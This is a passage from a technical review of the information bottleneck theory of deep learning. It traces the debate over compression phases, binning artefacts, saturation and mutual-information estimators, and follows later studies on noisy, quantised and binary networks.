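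The plots showed two phases. In the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. I(X;T) then fell over thousands of epochs, which moved the layers left across the information plane. The 50 networks followed very similar paths.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby explained the second phase by the noise in the gradients, the estimated directions in which to change the weights. Early in training, the gradients from different batches mostly agreed, so their mean was much larger than their standard deviation. After about 350 epochs, the training error was small and the standard deviation was much larger than the mean. The weights then diffused, moving almost at random among values that kept the training error low. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this diffusion leads to the most random weights compatible with a low training error, and that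 such weights minimise I(X;T) by leaving as much uncertainty as possible about the input.

They used the same mechanism to explain why depth helps. In simple diffusion, the time needed to remove information grows exponentially with the amount removed. Removing 6 nats in one layer would take e⁶, or about 403, units of time, while three layers that each remove 2 nats would need 3 × e², or about 22. In their experiment, a network with one hidden layer had still not learned the task well after 10,000 epochs, while a network with six hidden layers learned it well within 400.

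Their largest claim was that compression is the main reason deep networks do not overfit. But when they trained on only 5% of the strings, the second phase also removed information about the label, and they attributed the resulting overfitting largely to compression. They also said that the phases needed checking on larger problems. For MNIST they measured only the gradients, found the same change from agreement to noise, and inferred that compression would follow.

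### Saturation

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, disputed all three claims: that training has a compression phase, that gradient noise causes it and that it explains generalisation. They reproduced the 2017 plots with the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU, a widely used activation function that returns zero for negative net inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. With this change, I(X;T) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Because ReLU has no upper limit, they replaced the bins from −1 to 1 with 100 equal bins covering the range up to the largest activation seen during training.

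They traced the difference to saturation. Tanh is almost flat for large positive or negative net inputs, so very different net inputs produce nearly the same activation. They demonstrated this on a single tanh unit with a standard Gaussian input X and net input wX, where w is the weight.

With 30 bins, the top bin covers activations from 14/15, or 0.933, up to 1. The unit enters it when the net input exceeds 1.68. Take the inputs 0.5 and 1. At w = 1 their activations are 0.46 and 0.76, which are five bins apart. At w = 5 the activations are 0.987 and 0.9999, and both land in the top bin. This table follows the unit as its weight grows:

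| Weight | Inputs in the two end bins | Estimated I(X;T), nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 1.83 |
| 1 | 9% | 3.38 |
| 2 | 40% | 2.88 |
| 5 | 74% | 1.92 |
| 10 | 87% | 1.42 |
| Limit | 100% | 0.69 |

The estimate rises as the activations spread across the bins, then falls as they crowd into the two end bins, which separate only positive inputs from negative ones. The curve has both phases of the 2017 plots, although the example involves no learning. The unit loses no information at any weight in the table, because tanh is invertible.

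A ReLU unit in the same model outputs zero for half of the inputs. Its outputs for the other half spread over a range that grows with the weight. Each doubling of the weight spreads these outputs over twice as many bins and adds about half of ln 2, or 0.35 nats, to the estimate, so the estimate never decreases as the weight grows.

Saturation can explain the 2017 plots only if the weights grow during training, and Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had noted that they did. Saxe and colleagues also found that the activations in their tanh networks moved towards −1 and 1. Softsign, which levels off at both ends but more gently than tanh, gave modest compression, and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, gave none, which is also consistent with saturation as the cause.

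Saxe's team then changed only the bins, spacing their edges evenly in the net input instead of the activation. This made the bins much narrower near −1 and 1, and compression disappeared from most layers of the tanh network. With bins as fine as the computer's numerical precision, most layers stayed at 8.3 nats, the maximum for 4,096 inputs. Only the smallest layers near the output compressed, close to the end of training, when their activations were so near −1 or 1 that the computer stored different values as the same number.

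### Gradient noise and generalisation

To test whether gradient noise causes compression, Saxe's team trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which has no such noise because it uses every training example at each step. The tanh networks compressed about as much as before, and the ReLU networks again did not compress. This result damages the diffusion theory in either case. If the measured compression is real, it doesn't need gradient noise, and if it is an artefact of binning, there is no compression for the theory to explain.

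They also found a gap in the theoretical argument. Diffusion may well make the weights as random as possible, but this randomness is variation in the weights between training runs. I(X;T) concerns the uncertainty about the input in one trained network with fixed weights, and randomly drawn weights need not maximise that uncertainty. The change in the gradients after the early epochs also occurred in ReLU networks on MNIST and in linear networks, neither of which compressed, which undermines Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's inference of compression from the gradients on MNIST.

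For generalisation, Saxe and colleagues turned to deep linear networks, whose units simply return their net input. These networks learned to imitate another linear network from noisy examples. With Gaussian inputs, and with Gaussian noise added to the activations for the purpose of the calculation, I(X;T) has an exact formula, so no bins were needed. Together with the tanh and ReLU networks, they gave an example of every combination:

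| | Generalised well | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Compression in the plot | Tanh network, most of the data | Tanh network, 30% of the data |
| No compression in the plot | ReLU network; one linear network | Another linear network |

These cases show that a network can generalise without compressing in this measured sense, but compression may still sometimes help.

A network presumably has to ignore irrelevant inputs to generalise well, but it can do so without reducing the total information its representation holds about the input. In a further experiment, 30 inputs affected the correct output and 70 were noise. Information about the noise inputs rose at first and then fell during training, but information about the relevant inputs rose by more than that fall, so the total never declined. The network discarded irrelevant detail while it was learning the task, not in a separate phase afterwards.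 A plot of total I(X;T) may therefore not show the kind of forgetting that the information bottleneck objective favours.

### The reply from Tishby's side

The argument began on the public review site OpenReview, before the paper was published. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, recount that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby posted a reply there in 2017 titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". In it, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby accused the critics of not knowing how to estimate mutual information correctly and presented a ReLU network that did show both phases. Saxe's team responded with two further estimators. One adds a fixed amount of Gaussian noise to the activations, and the other is the nearest-neighbour method of Kraskov and colleagues. Both estimators showed compression in tanh layers but not in ReLU layers.

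*The Information Theory of Deep Learning* (Tishby, 2018), a set of lecture slides, called the saturation explanation "WRONG!" and showed two-phase plots for a ReLU network trained on MNIST. Tishby accepted that the theory requires finite precision or binning, but argued that the bins matched the "actual known resolution" and should not affect the network's performance. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the original experiment, in which the network passed on its activations at the computer's full precision, not in 30 steps. The second could be tested by rounding the activations to 30 levels and checking whether the network still classifies as well.

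In the slides, Tishby also conceded that networks can generalise well without apparent compression in their layers. He agreed that they can generalise well without gradient noise too, but maintained that noise speeds up training and reduces the data needed.

His main theoretical argument was a new version of the 2015 bound. With I(X;T) in bits and m training examples, it limits the generalisation error ε by

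ε² < [2^I(X;T) + ln(1/δ)] / (2m),

where δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. Each bit of compression is then worth about as much as doubling the training set. In the 2017 task, m was about 3,480. Ignoring the δ term, a layer that keeps all 12 bits has a limit of 0.77, which is useless for a task where guessing is wrong half the time. A layer that keeps one bit has a limit of 0.017. The formula shows why compression looked like such an attractive explanation. However, the ReLU networks generalised well without visible compression, so a poor limit evidently need not mean a poor network.

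### Adaptive bins

The ReLU result also had a measurement problem. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the largest activations in a ReLU network can differ by a factor of 100 between layers and stages of training. If 100 equal bins cover the range of the layer with the largest activations, a layer whose activations are a hundredth of that size falls entirely into the lowest bin, and its estimated mutual information is zero. The estimate rises as the layer's activations grow during training, which could hide real compression.

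A linear unit shows the error most clearly, because changing its weight only rescales its output and cannot change the information. *Comparing activation functions for a minimal model*, part of the documentation for the deep-bottleneck software project, repeated the one-unit experiment and found that even a linear unit appeared to gain information with fixed bins. When the bins covered only the range of the unit's outputs at each weight, the estimate stayed constant. The estimates for tanh, softplus and ELU still fell at large weights, although softplus and ELU level off at only one end.

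Chelombiev and colleagues refitted the bins for each layer at each epoch so that every bin contained the same number of distinct activation values. They also tried a second estimator, which adds Gaussian noise and scales its variance according to the layer's largest activation. They used the task from 2017 and networks with hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 units. In one ReLU network, both adaptive methods showed compression in hidden layers where the corresponding fixed methods had shown little or none.

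Other ReLU networks behaved differently, although only their random starting weights had changed. Some compressed first and gained information later, some only gained it, and some did neither. These changes mostly cancelled out when averaged over 50 networks. An averaged plot with no compression phase, like the ones Saxe's team had published for ReLU, can therefore hide individual networks that compress. Tanh networks compressed consistently and the most strongly. Networks using ELU, Swish and a centred version of softplus also compressed on average, so an activation function does not have to saturate at both ends for compression to occur.

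Equal-count bins depend only on the order of the values in a layer. Tanh preserves that order, so binning a layer's activations this way gives the same result as binning its net inputs, unless the computer has rounded different activations to the same number. Squeezing alone therefore cannot produce compression in these plots, which must come from either that rounding or a change in how the layer's units respond relative to one another. This makes Chelombiev's results better evidence of a change in the network than the 2017 plots, but the researcher still chooses the number of bins, and the team acknowledged that it had not derived its methods rigorously.

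Chelombiev's team also tested L2 regularisation, a common way to reduce overfitting by penalising large weights. It made ReLU networks compress strongly on average, although the effect was barely visible with the smallest penalty. Larger penalties drew the layers closer to a single point on the information plane. Test accuracy kept improving late in training instead of declining. Shrinking all of a layer's activations by the same factor would not change their order, so smaller activations alone cannot explain this compression.

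Comparing networks gave weaker evidence for a link between compression and generalisation. Chelombiev's team scored each network's compression by how far I(X;T) had fallen from its maximum by the end of training. The score for hidden layers did not correlate significantly with accuracy. The score for the output layer did, but this is weak evidence that compression causes generalisation, because learning the task well could itself make the output layer compress.

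### A change in the network or in the measurement?

By 2019, researchers no longer disputed what the plots looked like. Lorenzen and colleagues later retrained both kinds of network 50 times and again found compression with tanh and 30 bins, but none with ReLU and 100 bins. Using 100 or 256 bins for tanh raised the estimates, but the two phases remained visible in the layers the plot could still separate. Using 30 bins for ReLU made some layers appear to hold more information about the label than earlier ones, which the data processing inequality forbids.

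What remained in dispute was whether a leftward movement in the plot meant that the network had changed what it kept or only that its activations had moved relative to the bins. The single tanh unit shows how much depends on the bins. Its inputs remain distinguishable as its weight grows, yet three reasonable choices give three different histories:

| Bins | Estimated I(X;T) as the weight grows |
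|---|---|
| 30 equal steps of activation | Rises, then falls towards 0.69 nats |
| Equal steps of net input | Rises |
| 30 bins with equal numbers of inputs | Stays at 3.40 nats |

The two sides drew opposite conclusions from this dependence. Tishby argued in his slides that the theory needs binning or noise, because without it a layer that scrambles its input beyond recognition still counts as keeping all the information. In an updated version of their paper, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) argued that the plots largely reflect the assumptions researchers make to get a finite value for mutual information, whose true value is typically infinite in a noiseless network with continuous activations. On that view, a more accurate estimator would not resolve the disagreement, because the bins or noise define the quantity it estimates.

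Later defenders of the theory pointed to more cases of compression. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) answers Saxe's team by citing several studies that observed compression in ReLU networks. It also reports that bin size strongly influences I(X;T), and that one of those studies found compression only with weight decay, a penalty similar to L2 regularisation. According to Lorenzen's team, Geiger's review lists six studies that observed a compression phase, six that did not and nine with mixed results.

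## Can a deterministic network lose information about its input?

A network without noise loses information whenever it gives two different inputs exactly the same activations. ReLU units do this easily, because they output zero for every negative net input. A tanh unit gives different net inputs different activations, though these may be very close together. Training therefore almost never changes I(X;T) in the tanh networks that started the compression dispute, so the changes in their information plane curves must come from something else.

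### Infinite or constant

For a single unit T = tanh(wX), with X uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, I(X;T) is infinite for any nonzero w, whether 0.01 or 100. If we divide the range of X into n equal intervals, T determines which interval X lies in, because tanh is invertible. By the data processing inequality, I(X;T) is therefore at least ln n, which is 6.9 nats for a thousand intervals and 13.8 for a million, and n can be arbitrarily large. At w = 0, the output is constant and I(X;T) is zero.

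Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved the same for whole networks. Their theorem covers tanh, sigmoid and leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative net inputs by a small number instead of replacing them with zero. If the input distribution is at least partly continuous, I(X;T) is infinite in every layer for almost every choice of weights. This holds even for narrow layers, because a single real number can hold unlimited detail in its decimal places.

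The theorem does not cover ordinary ReLU, but I(X;T) is often infinite there too. If X is a standard Gaussian variable, a unit that computes max(0, X) outputs zero for half of the inputs, so they can't be told apart. It passes on the other half exactly, so I(X;T) is still infinite. An infinite value therefore doesn't show that a network has kept all the information about its input. The value can be finite if a ReLU layer has only a few possible outputs, for instance when the inputs fall into separate regions and the output is constant on each.

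Researchers often avoid infinite mutual information by treating the N examples in a dataset as the only possible inputs, all equally likely. A tanh unit then gives two examples x and x′ the same output only if their net inputs are equal, which requires w·(x − x′) = 0. A dataset has finitely many pairs, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution will, with probability one, satisfy none of these equations. I(X;T) is then ln N, which is 8.3 nats for the 4,096 strings of the 2017 task and 11.0 for the 60,000 training images of MNIST. It can change only when the outputs for two examples merge or separate. Amjad and Geiger note that its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot minimise it either.

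Digital images are a borderline case between discrete and continuous inputs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels each, so its entropy is at most 4,347 nats. Geiger recommends modelling such inputs as continuous. The true entropy is finite but probably far above the log of any practical sample size, so an analyst could not distinguish it from an infinite one.

### What a finite MINE estimate means

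MINE returns a finite estimate even when the true mutual information is infinite. The estimate depends on how precisely the critic can match activations to inputs, which in turn depends on the critic's size, its training and the sample. For the single tanh unit, a critic that matches them to within a hundredth of the range of X gives 4.6 nats, and one that matches them to within a thousandth gives 6.9. If the means in the bound are computed exactly, both figures are valid lower bounds on the true value, but neither can be used to distinguish one set of weights from another.

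Suppose that MINE's estimate for this unit fell from 7 nats to 5 as w grew from 1 to 5. The unit would have lost no information, but saturation would squeeze the activations of the larger inputs together, so the critic would need a much steeper function to tell them apart. The fall could therefore reflect a real change in the geometry of the activations. Binning is also sensitive to this geometry, but the researcher chooses the resolution and can report it. Nobody knows the resolution of a trained critic, and it can differ between layers or training runs.

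If the dataset is the whole population of inputs, a critic that memorised every pair would reach the correct answer, ln N. For MNIST's training images, this is 11.0 nats for every layer without collisions, so any difference between such layers would come from estimation error. Amjad and Geiger write that such estimates reflect the estimator and the dataset more than the true mutual information. The problem does not affect I(T;Y), which cannot exceed 2.30 nats for ten classes.

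### What bins measure

A binned estimate of I(X;T) is the entropy of the binned activations. Goldfeld and colleagues argue that this entropy is a useful measure of clustering. It is high when activations spread over many bins and low when they gather in a few. With very narrow bins, it stays at its maximum in most layers, as Saxe's team found.

Geiger interprets many published information planes as descriptions of the geometry of a network's activations. If each class forms a cluster that fits into its own bin, the binned I(T;Y) rises to the entropy of the label and the binned I(X;T) falls to the same value, so clustering can produce both phases of the 2017 plots. Estimators that add noise to the activations behave similarly, except that the result depends on the size of the noise instead of the bin width. Geiger therefore argues that two information planes can contradict each other only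 if they come from the same estimator, because different estimators measure different quantities even when the axes have the same labels.

This also explains why binned estimates can violate the data processing inequality. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's full activations, not from their bin numbers. Geiger cites a network in which a layer of 2 units fed a layer of 12. The binned I(X;T) was higher in the wider layer throughout training because 12 units have far more possible combinations of bins.

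In wide layers, binning can miss clustering. Goldfeld's team trained a convolutional network on MNIST and gave each unit only two bins. The estimate stayed near ln 10,000, or 9.21 nats, in every layer throughout training, because nearly all of the 10,000 images had their own combination of bins. Yet after one pass through the data, the last two layers placed images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits. The binned entropy of most individual units in the third layer also fell during training. A flat curve for a wide layer is therefore weak evidence against geometric compression.

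### Noise inside the network

Goldfeld and colleagues made I(X;T) finite by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation β to every hidden unit. Each layer passed its noisy activations to the next, during both training and measurement. Saxe's team had added noise only when calculating the estimate. When the noise is part of the network, later layers cannot recover the information it hides, and the data processing inequality holds.

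Their simplest example is one tanh unit with four equally likely inputs. It learns to separate the input 3 from the inputs −3, −1 and 1, which belong to the other class. Its bias settles near −2.3w, so its activation before noise is tanh(w(X − 2.3)). With β = 0.01, growing weights have this effect:

| Weight | Activations for −3, −1, 1 and 3 | I(X;T) without noise | I(X;T) with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
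| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.92, −0.76, −0.37, 0.21 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 1 | −1.00, −1.00, −0.86, 0.60 | 1.39 | 1.04 |
| 3 | −1.00, −1.00, −1.00, 0.97 | 1.39 | 0.56 |

Without noise, the unit keeps all four inputs distinct at every weight except zero. With noise, I(X;T) is roughly the log of the number of distinguishable groups of inputs, adjusted for their unequal sizes. It falls each time another input merges with the others in its class. If the noise is much larger, the three inputs that share a class are never distinguishable from one another, and I(X;T) only rises as the two classes separate.

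Larger networks have no such simple answer, but the researchers know the distribution of the noise, which makes estimation easier. They run the inputs through the network, center a Gaussian of width β on each activation's value before its own noise is added, and calculate the entropy of the resulting mixture. They then subtract the average entropy that remains when the input is fixed and only the noise varies. The upper bound on the error still grows exponentially with the number of units. For the 2017 network, guaranteeing an error of at most about 0.8 nats would have required 4 billion samples. Goldfeld's team used 4 million after checking that more did not change the result.

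They tested the 2017 task and architecture with several variations:

| Network | Noise β | Test accuracy | I(X;T) during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 0.005 | 97% | Rises, then falls |
| Tanh, weight matrices kept nearly orthonormal | 0.005 | 98% | Almost no fall |
| Linear | 0.01 | 89% | Falls |

In the first network, information in the last hidden layer rose until about epoch 28 and dropped once the activations began to cluster, around epoch 80. Saturation then pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the layer's range. In the second network, the constraint on the weights kept most units from saturating, and both the tight clusters and the drop in information disappeared. The linear network cannot saturate, but it still formed clusters as it projected the data into fewer dimensions. In ReLU networks, some activations gathered at zero while others spread out, so the total information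 stayed roughly constant.

These results support the view that clustering causes compression in noisy networks, since I(X;T) changed with clustering whether or not the units saturated. The second network generalised slightly better than the first even though it didn't compress, but one pair of networks is too little evidence to show whether compression helps generalisation.

### Does the noisy network stand for the original?

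Goldfeld's team trained convolutional networks on MNIST at different noise levels, using eight random initializations for each, to see how much the noise changes a network.

| Noise β | Validation errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 ± 4.6 |
| 0.05 | 50 ± 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 51 ± 6.9 |
| 0.2 | 86 ± 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 2,200 ± 520 |

Up to β = 0.1, the noise hardly affects accuracy, and the representations resemble those of the noiseless network, although less closely in the middle layers. A noisy network can therefore be a good model of how the original arranges its activations. But this evidence comes from the image networks, and the estimates of I(X;T) come from the much smaller networks used for the 2017 task. The researchers acknowledge that they sometimes used more noise than was best for performance, because low noise makes I(X;T) harder to estimate.

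Even if the noisy network closely matched the original, its I(X;T) would not estimate the original's. If a unit's activations spread smoothly over a range much wider than the noise, halving the noise level β adds about 0.69 nats to I(X;T). As β approaches zero, I(X;T) approaches the noiseless value, which is infinite or constant. Changing β can also change the shape of the curve. When the team doubled β to 0.01 in the tanh network, the activations still clustered, but I(X;T) fell only very mildly. The experiments show that the original network probably clusters its inputs, which the team also observed directly in noiseless networks, but they do not show that it loses information about those inputs.

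Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023) also object in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* that, in practice, few people use networks with this kind of noise.

### When the input determines the label

The information bottleneck has a separate difficulty when each input has only one correct label, as in most image classification. In *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) examined the highest I(T;Y) that a representation can achieve for a given I(X;T). Plotted against I(X;T), this maximum is generally a curve, and varying β in the objective I(X;T) − βI(T;Y) should trace it out. When the input determines the label, the curve becomes two straight lines. I(T;Y) can equal I(X;T) until both reach H(Y), the entropy of the label, and cannot rise further. For ten equally common digits, the lines meet at 2.30 nats on both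 axes.

The best representation is then a constant that ignores the input for any β below 1, and the label itself for any β above 1. At exactly 1, every point on the sloping line is equally good. Varying β therefore does not produce a gradual series of more detailed representations. Kolchinsky and colleagues propose squaring I(X;T) in the objective, which gives each point on the slope its own β.

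But the points on the slope need not be interesting. A representation that shows the correct digit half the time, at random, and a blank otherwise holds 1.15 nats about both the image and the label. It is optimal for that level of compression, but it is not a useful summary of the image. An optimal position on the information plane is therefore weak evidence that a layer has learned something worthwhile.

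The result also limits how layers can differ. Later layers cannot recover lost information about the label, so in a classifier that makes few errors, every layer must hold nearly all of H(Y). Layers can still differ in I(X;T), but they cannot give up much information about the label to compress the input further, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had suggested later layers do. Their task had slightly random labels, so these conclusions hold only approximately there. In a dataset where each input appears once, the input always determines the recorded label, even if the labelling was unreliable.

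### Dropout, binary units and slices

Dropout is a more common source of noise, but Adilova and colleagues proved that the usual kind, which switches units off at random, does not make I(X;T) finite. In a layer of 128 units that switches off 20% of them, all the units stay on with probability 4 × 10⁻¹³. When they do, the activations carry infinite information about a continuous input, so the average over all cases is also infinite. Not knowing which units are off reduces this information by at most 128 × ln 2, or 89 nats, which still leaves it infinite.

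Gaussian dropout instead multiplies each activation by a random number with mean 1. Adilova's team proved that I(X;T) is then finite under fairly mild conditions, such as bounded inputs with a bounded density in a ReLU network. If each layer receives input only from the layer before it, one dropout layer also keeps I(X;T) finite in every later layer. The noise grows with the activation, so rescaling the whole layer leaves I(X;T) unchanged, whereas with additive noise, shrinking the activations is enough to lower it. A fall under Gaussian dropout must therefore come from inputs becoming harder to distinguish relative to the size of their activations. Measurements with either additive noise or dropout describe the network with its noise on, but people normally switch dropout off when they use a trained network.

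Another approach is to build the bins into the network. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, study hidden units that output only 0 or 1. For a layer of D such units, I(X;T) equals the entropy of the activations and is at most D ln 2. The next layer receives only these zeros and ones, so it cannot distinguish two inputs that produce the same pattern. A fall in the true I(X;T) is therefore information compression in the strict sense, but these networks differ from the ones in the original dispute. The gradient of a step function is zero almost everywhere, so training needs a substitute for the gradient.

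Mutual information is hard to estimate in wide layers, even when the units are binary. Nothnagel and Geiger calculate that 10,000 examples are enough for a reliable estimate in layers of up to about ten units, and that 800 are enough for up to about seven. In wider layers, most examples produce a unique pattern, and the estimate levels off at ln N, where N is the number of examples. For 20 independent fair bits, the true entropy is 13.9 nats, but an estimate from 1,000 samples cannot exceed 6.9 nats.

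Goldfeld and Greenewald (2021), in *Sliced Mutual Information*, replace the quantity itself. They project each variable onto a random direction, which reduces it to one number, and average the mutual information between the two numbers over many pairs of directions:

SI(A;B) = mean over θ and φ of I(θᵀA; φᵀB).

With m pairs of directions and n samples, the error in estimating sliced mutual information (SI) shrinks roughly as m^(−1/2) + n^(−1/2), with no exponential dependence on dimension. Like mutual information, SI is zero only if the variables are independent. It can be finite when I(X;T) is infinite, because one projection of the input usually leaves most of the input unknown. For the single tanh unit, however, there is only one direction, so SI equals I(X;T) and is also infinite.

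Goldfeld and Greenewald stress that SI is not a proxy for mutual information, and Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues (2025) show in *Curse of Slicing* how much the two can differ. When T is a perfect copy of an input with independent Gaussian components, I(X;T) is infinite in any number of dimensions. By their formula, SI is 0.69 nats in two dimensions, 0.06 in ten and 0.005 in a hundred. The range of possible SI values can therefore be very different for two layers of different widths.

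SI can also stay unchanged under compression. Suppose X and T each have ten independent Gaussian components, and each component of T has a correlation of 0.9 with its partner in X. I(X;T) is 8.3 nats and SI is 0.046. If every unit in T becomes a copy of the first, I(X;T) drops to 0.83 nats but SI stays at 0.046, because a random direction in X is, on average, as informative about that one unit as it was about a random direction in the original T. If the components of X also become copies of one another, SI rises to 0.83. Semenenko and colleagues describe this as a bias towards redundancy.

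SI is more clearly useful for measuring what a layer reveals about the labels. In *Using Sliced Mutual Information to Study Memorization and Generalization*, Wongso, Ghosh and Motani (2023) treat SI(T;Y) as the average label information in random linear projections of a layer. If two equally common classes do not overlap, I(T;Y) is 0.69 nats however wide the gap between them. The paper proves a lower bound on SI(T;Y) that rises as the gap widens relative to the size of the classes, so SI can reflect geometric separation that does not affect mutual information.

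## What have later measurements found about compression and generalisation?

Since 2019, researchers have looked for compression in image classifiers, in a program learning to play a video game and in large language models. Their results disagree partly because they measured different quantities under the same name. Several teams used MINE, and its known biases affect what their curves can show.

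### MINE inside trained networks

Elad, Haviv and colleagues (2019), in *Direct Validation of the Information Bottleneck Principle for Deep Nets*, did not ask whether ordinary training compresses. They trained layers to compress and checked whether the resulting network classified well. Starting with the first layer, they maximised

I(T;Y) − β I(X;T + noise),

then froze the layer and moved on to the next. In this version, a larger β means more compression. Neural critics estimated both terms. Elad and colleagues added the Gaussian noise only for the measurement, so the network stayed deterministic and each layer passed on clean activations.

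Plain MINE failed to estimate the second term, the mutual information between the images and the noisy activations. In a three-layer network with random weights, the true value grows without limit as the noise shrinks, but MINE's estimate did not. To recognise a true pair, the critic first had to learn the function that the network computes. Elad and colleagues therefore built a copy of the network's layers into the critic, so that it only had to compare the copy's output for an image with the noisy activations. The estimate then grew as the noise shrank.

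| Training data | Ordinary training | I(T;Y) alone | I(T;Y) with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1% of images | 85.78% | 85.12% | 86.57% |
| MNIST, all images | 97.73% | 97.77% | 98.09% |
| CIFAR-10, all images | 58.23% | 60.59% | 61.75% |

Elad and colleagues call these test accuracies strong evidence for the information bottleneck theory. The penalty raised accuracy in every row, by up to 1.45 percentage points, but it need not remove any information from the network. For one linear unit with weight w, a standard Gaussian input and measurement noise with standard deviation 0.1, the penalised quantity is 0.5 ln(1 + 100w²). Reducing w from 1 to 0.1 lowers it from 2.31 nats to 0.35, but the next layer can multiply the noiseless activation by ten and recover the original. Elad and colleagues also point out that the penalty acts as a kind of weight decay, a standard way to reduce overfitting.

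The first term has a similar weakness, because a noiseless layer usually keeps all the label information even with random weights. Training mainly makes the label easier for the critic to extract. The experiment therefore shows that layers trained against a critic can classify well, but not that they do so because they discard information.

Pei and Hou (2019), in *Learning Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, applied MINE to an agent learning the video game Pong with A2C, a method that trains a network both to choose actions and to predict the future score. Every few updates, they trained MINE's critic on a batch of game frames and their representations to estimate I(X;T). The estimate rose and later fell, which they interpret as the two phases described in 2017. A second agent, whose objective penalised I(X;T), went through both phases faster.

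Pei and Hou computed each estimate on the same batch that trained the critic, so much of the estimate may come from the critic memorising pairs. In a batch of 64, for example, memorisation alone could produce about 4.2 nats, or more if a shuffle leaves no true pair in place. Memorising is easier when the representations of different frames are far apart, so the curve may partly reflect how spread out those representations were.

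Reinforcement learning adds another problem, because the agent generates its own inputs by playing. As it improves, it sees different frames, and if these are less varied, I(X;T) can fall even though the network represents each frame exactly as before. Using one fixed set of frames throughout training, and scoring the critic on held-out frames, would rule out both explanations.

Namekawa and Tezuka, in *Information Preserving Dimensionality Reduction for Mutual Information Analysis of Deep Learning*, report that MINE makes significant errors on high-dimensional activations. They reduced the activations before running MINE, using principal component analysis, a convolutional network or global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean. On 5,000 samples from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, all three methods gave more stable estimates than plain MINE, although stability is weak evidence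 of accuracy. The convolutional network's estimates were the least stable of the three. Pooling has no settings to tune, but they suspect that it underestimates the mutual information, which is plausible because averaging discards where in the image a feature occurred.

### Compressing first, then estimating

*Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2023) also compressed the data first, but replaced MINE with a nearest-neighbour entropy estimator. The researchers tested the method on pairs of synthetic images with known mutual information. The images were 16 or 32 pixels wide and showed rectangles or blurred spots. With 5,000 pairs, their best version was the most accurate of the methods they compared, which included MINE on the uncompressed images. The test suited the method because only two or four hidden numbers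 determined each image, and an autoencoder could recover them.

Compression can provably lose all the information that one variable carries about another. For any amount of mutual information, there are pairs of variables that share that amount, but the linear summary of one with the lowest reconstruction error retains none of it. This happens, for example, when most of an input's variation is noise and the summary drops the small component that determines the other variable.

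Butakov and colleagues followed a five-layer convolutional network as it learned to classify MNIST digits. They applied weak Gaussian dropout after every layer to keep I(X;T) finite. They reduced each image to four numbers with an autoencoder, and each layer's output to four with principal component analysis. They found no clear large-scale compression phase. Instead, I(X;T) went through several smaller rises and falls, whose number varied from layer to layer. The first fall coincided with the training loss starting to drop faster, whereas Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had placed compression after the error was already small.

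These curves describe only coarse features. According to an estimate that Butakov and colleagues cite, MNIST digits vary in about 12 or 13 independent ways, so four numbers omit much of what distinguishes one image from another. A layer could discard fine detail without changing the plot.

*Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reports both a fitting phase and a compression phase in a four-layer network trained on MNIST. However, the network was a deep variational bottleneck, a type whose training objective normally penalises I(X;T), so the result is weak evidence that ordinary training causes compression.

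### Quantised networks

Lorenzen and colleagues computed mutual information directly on the 2017 task instead of estimating it. During training, they rounded every activation to one of 2^k evenly spaced values between its layer's lowest and highest activations, and passed only the rounded value to the next layer, so the network learned to work with the rounding. Because the 4,096 input strings are the whole population, they could calculate I(X;T) exactly by counting the distinct activation patterns.

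Information about the label rose in every layer. The output layer compressed in all experiments. With tanh activations, only the last hidden layer also compressed, and with ReLU no hidden layer did. In networks with many units per layer, every input remained distinguishable even at low precision, so there was no compression to observe.

These results partly support both sides. Saturation, which Saxe's team had blamed for a false appearance of compression, causes real information loss in a quantised network. With 8-bit tanh activations between −1 and 1, for example, every net input above about 3.1 rounds to 1, so the next layer receives the same value for all of them. The 2017 study binned activations only for its analysis, so the next layer in its network still received the unbinned values. Lorenzen's result therefore shows that a low-precision tanh network can compress in the strict sense,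 but not that the original network did.

In May 2026, Nothnagel and Geiger objected that such measurements need far more data on real images. A layer of eight units with 8-bit activations has k = 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible patterns. They require the number of samples to be about

(k / log₂ k)²,

which is roughly 10³⁵. MNIST has 70,000 images. They add that Lorenzen's estimates were close to their ceiling of ln N early in training.

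The objection does not apply to the 4,096 strings. For images its main point is correct, but 10³⁵ is much too high. Below the sample size given by the formula, a more sophisticated estimator could have a smaller worst-case error than simple counting. But counting is already accurate with far fewer samples, because its bias is at most about k/(2N) nats for k possible patterns and N samples. Ten samples per possible pattern, or about 10²⁰ in total, would keep the bias below 0.05 nats. That is still far too many samples in practice, unless the layer uses only a tiny fraction of its patterns, which nobody can know in advance.

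### Binary networks

Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks with binary hidden units and layers small enough to measure I(X;T). They used the 2017 task, MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and varied the architecture and the strength of weight decay. They scored compression as the fall in I(X;T) from its peak to its average over the last 50 of 3,000 epochs, divided by the peak. Every group of experiments showed some compression, and most scores were at least 25%.

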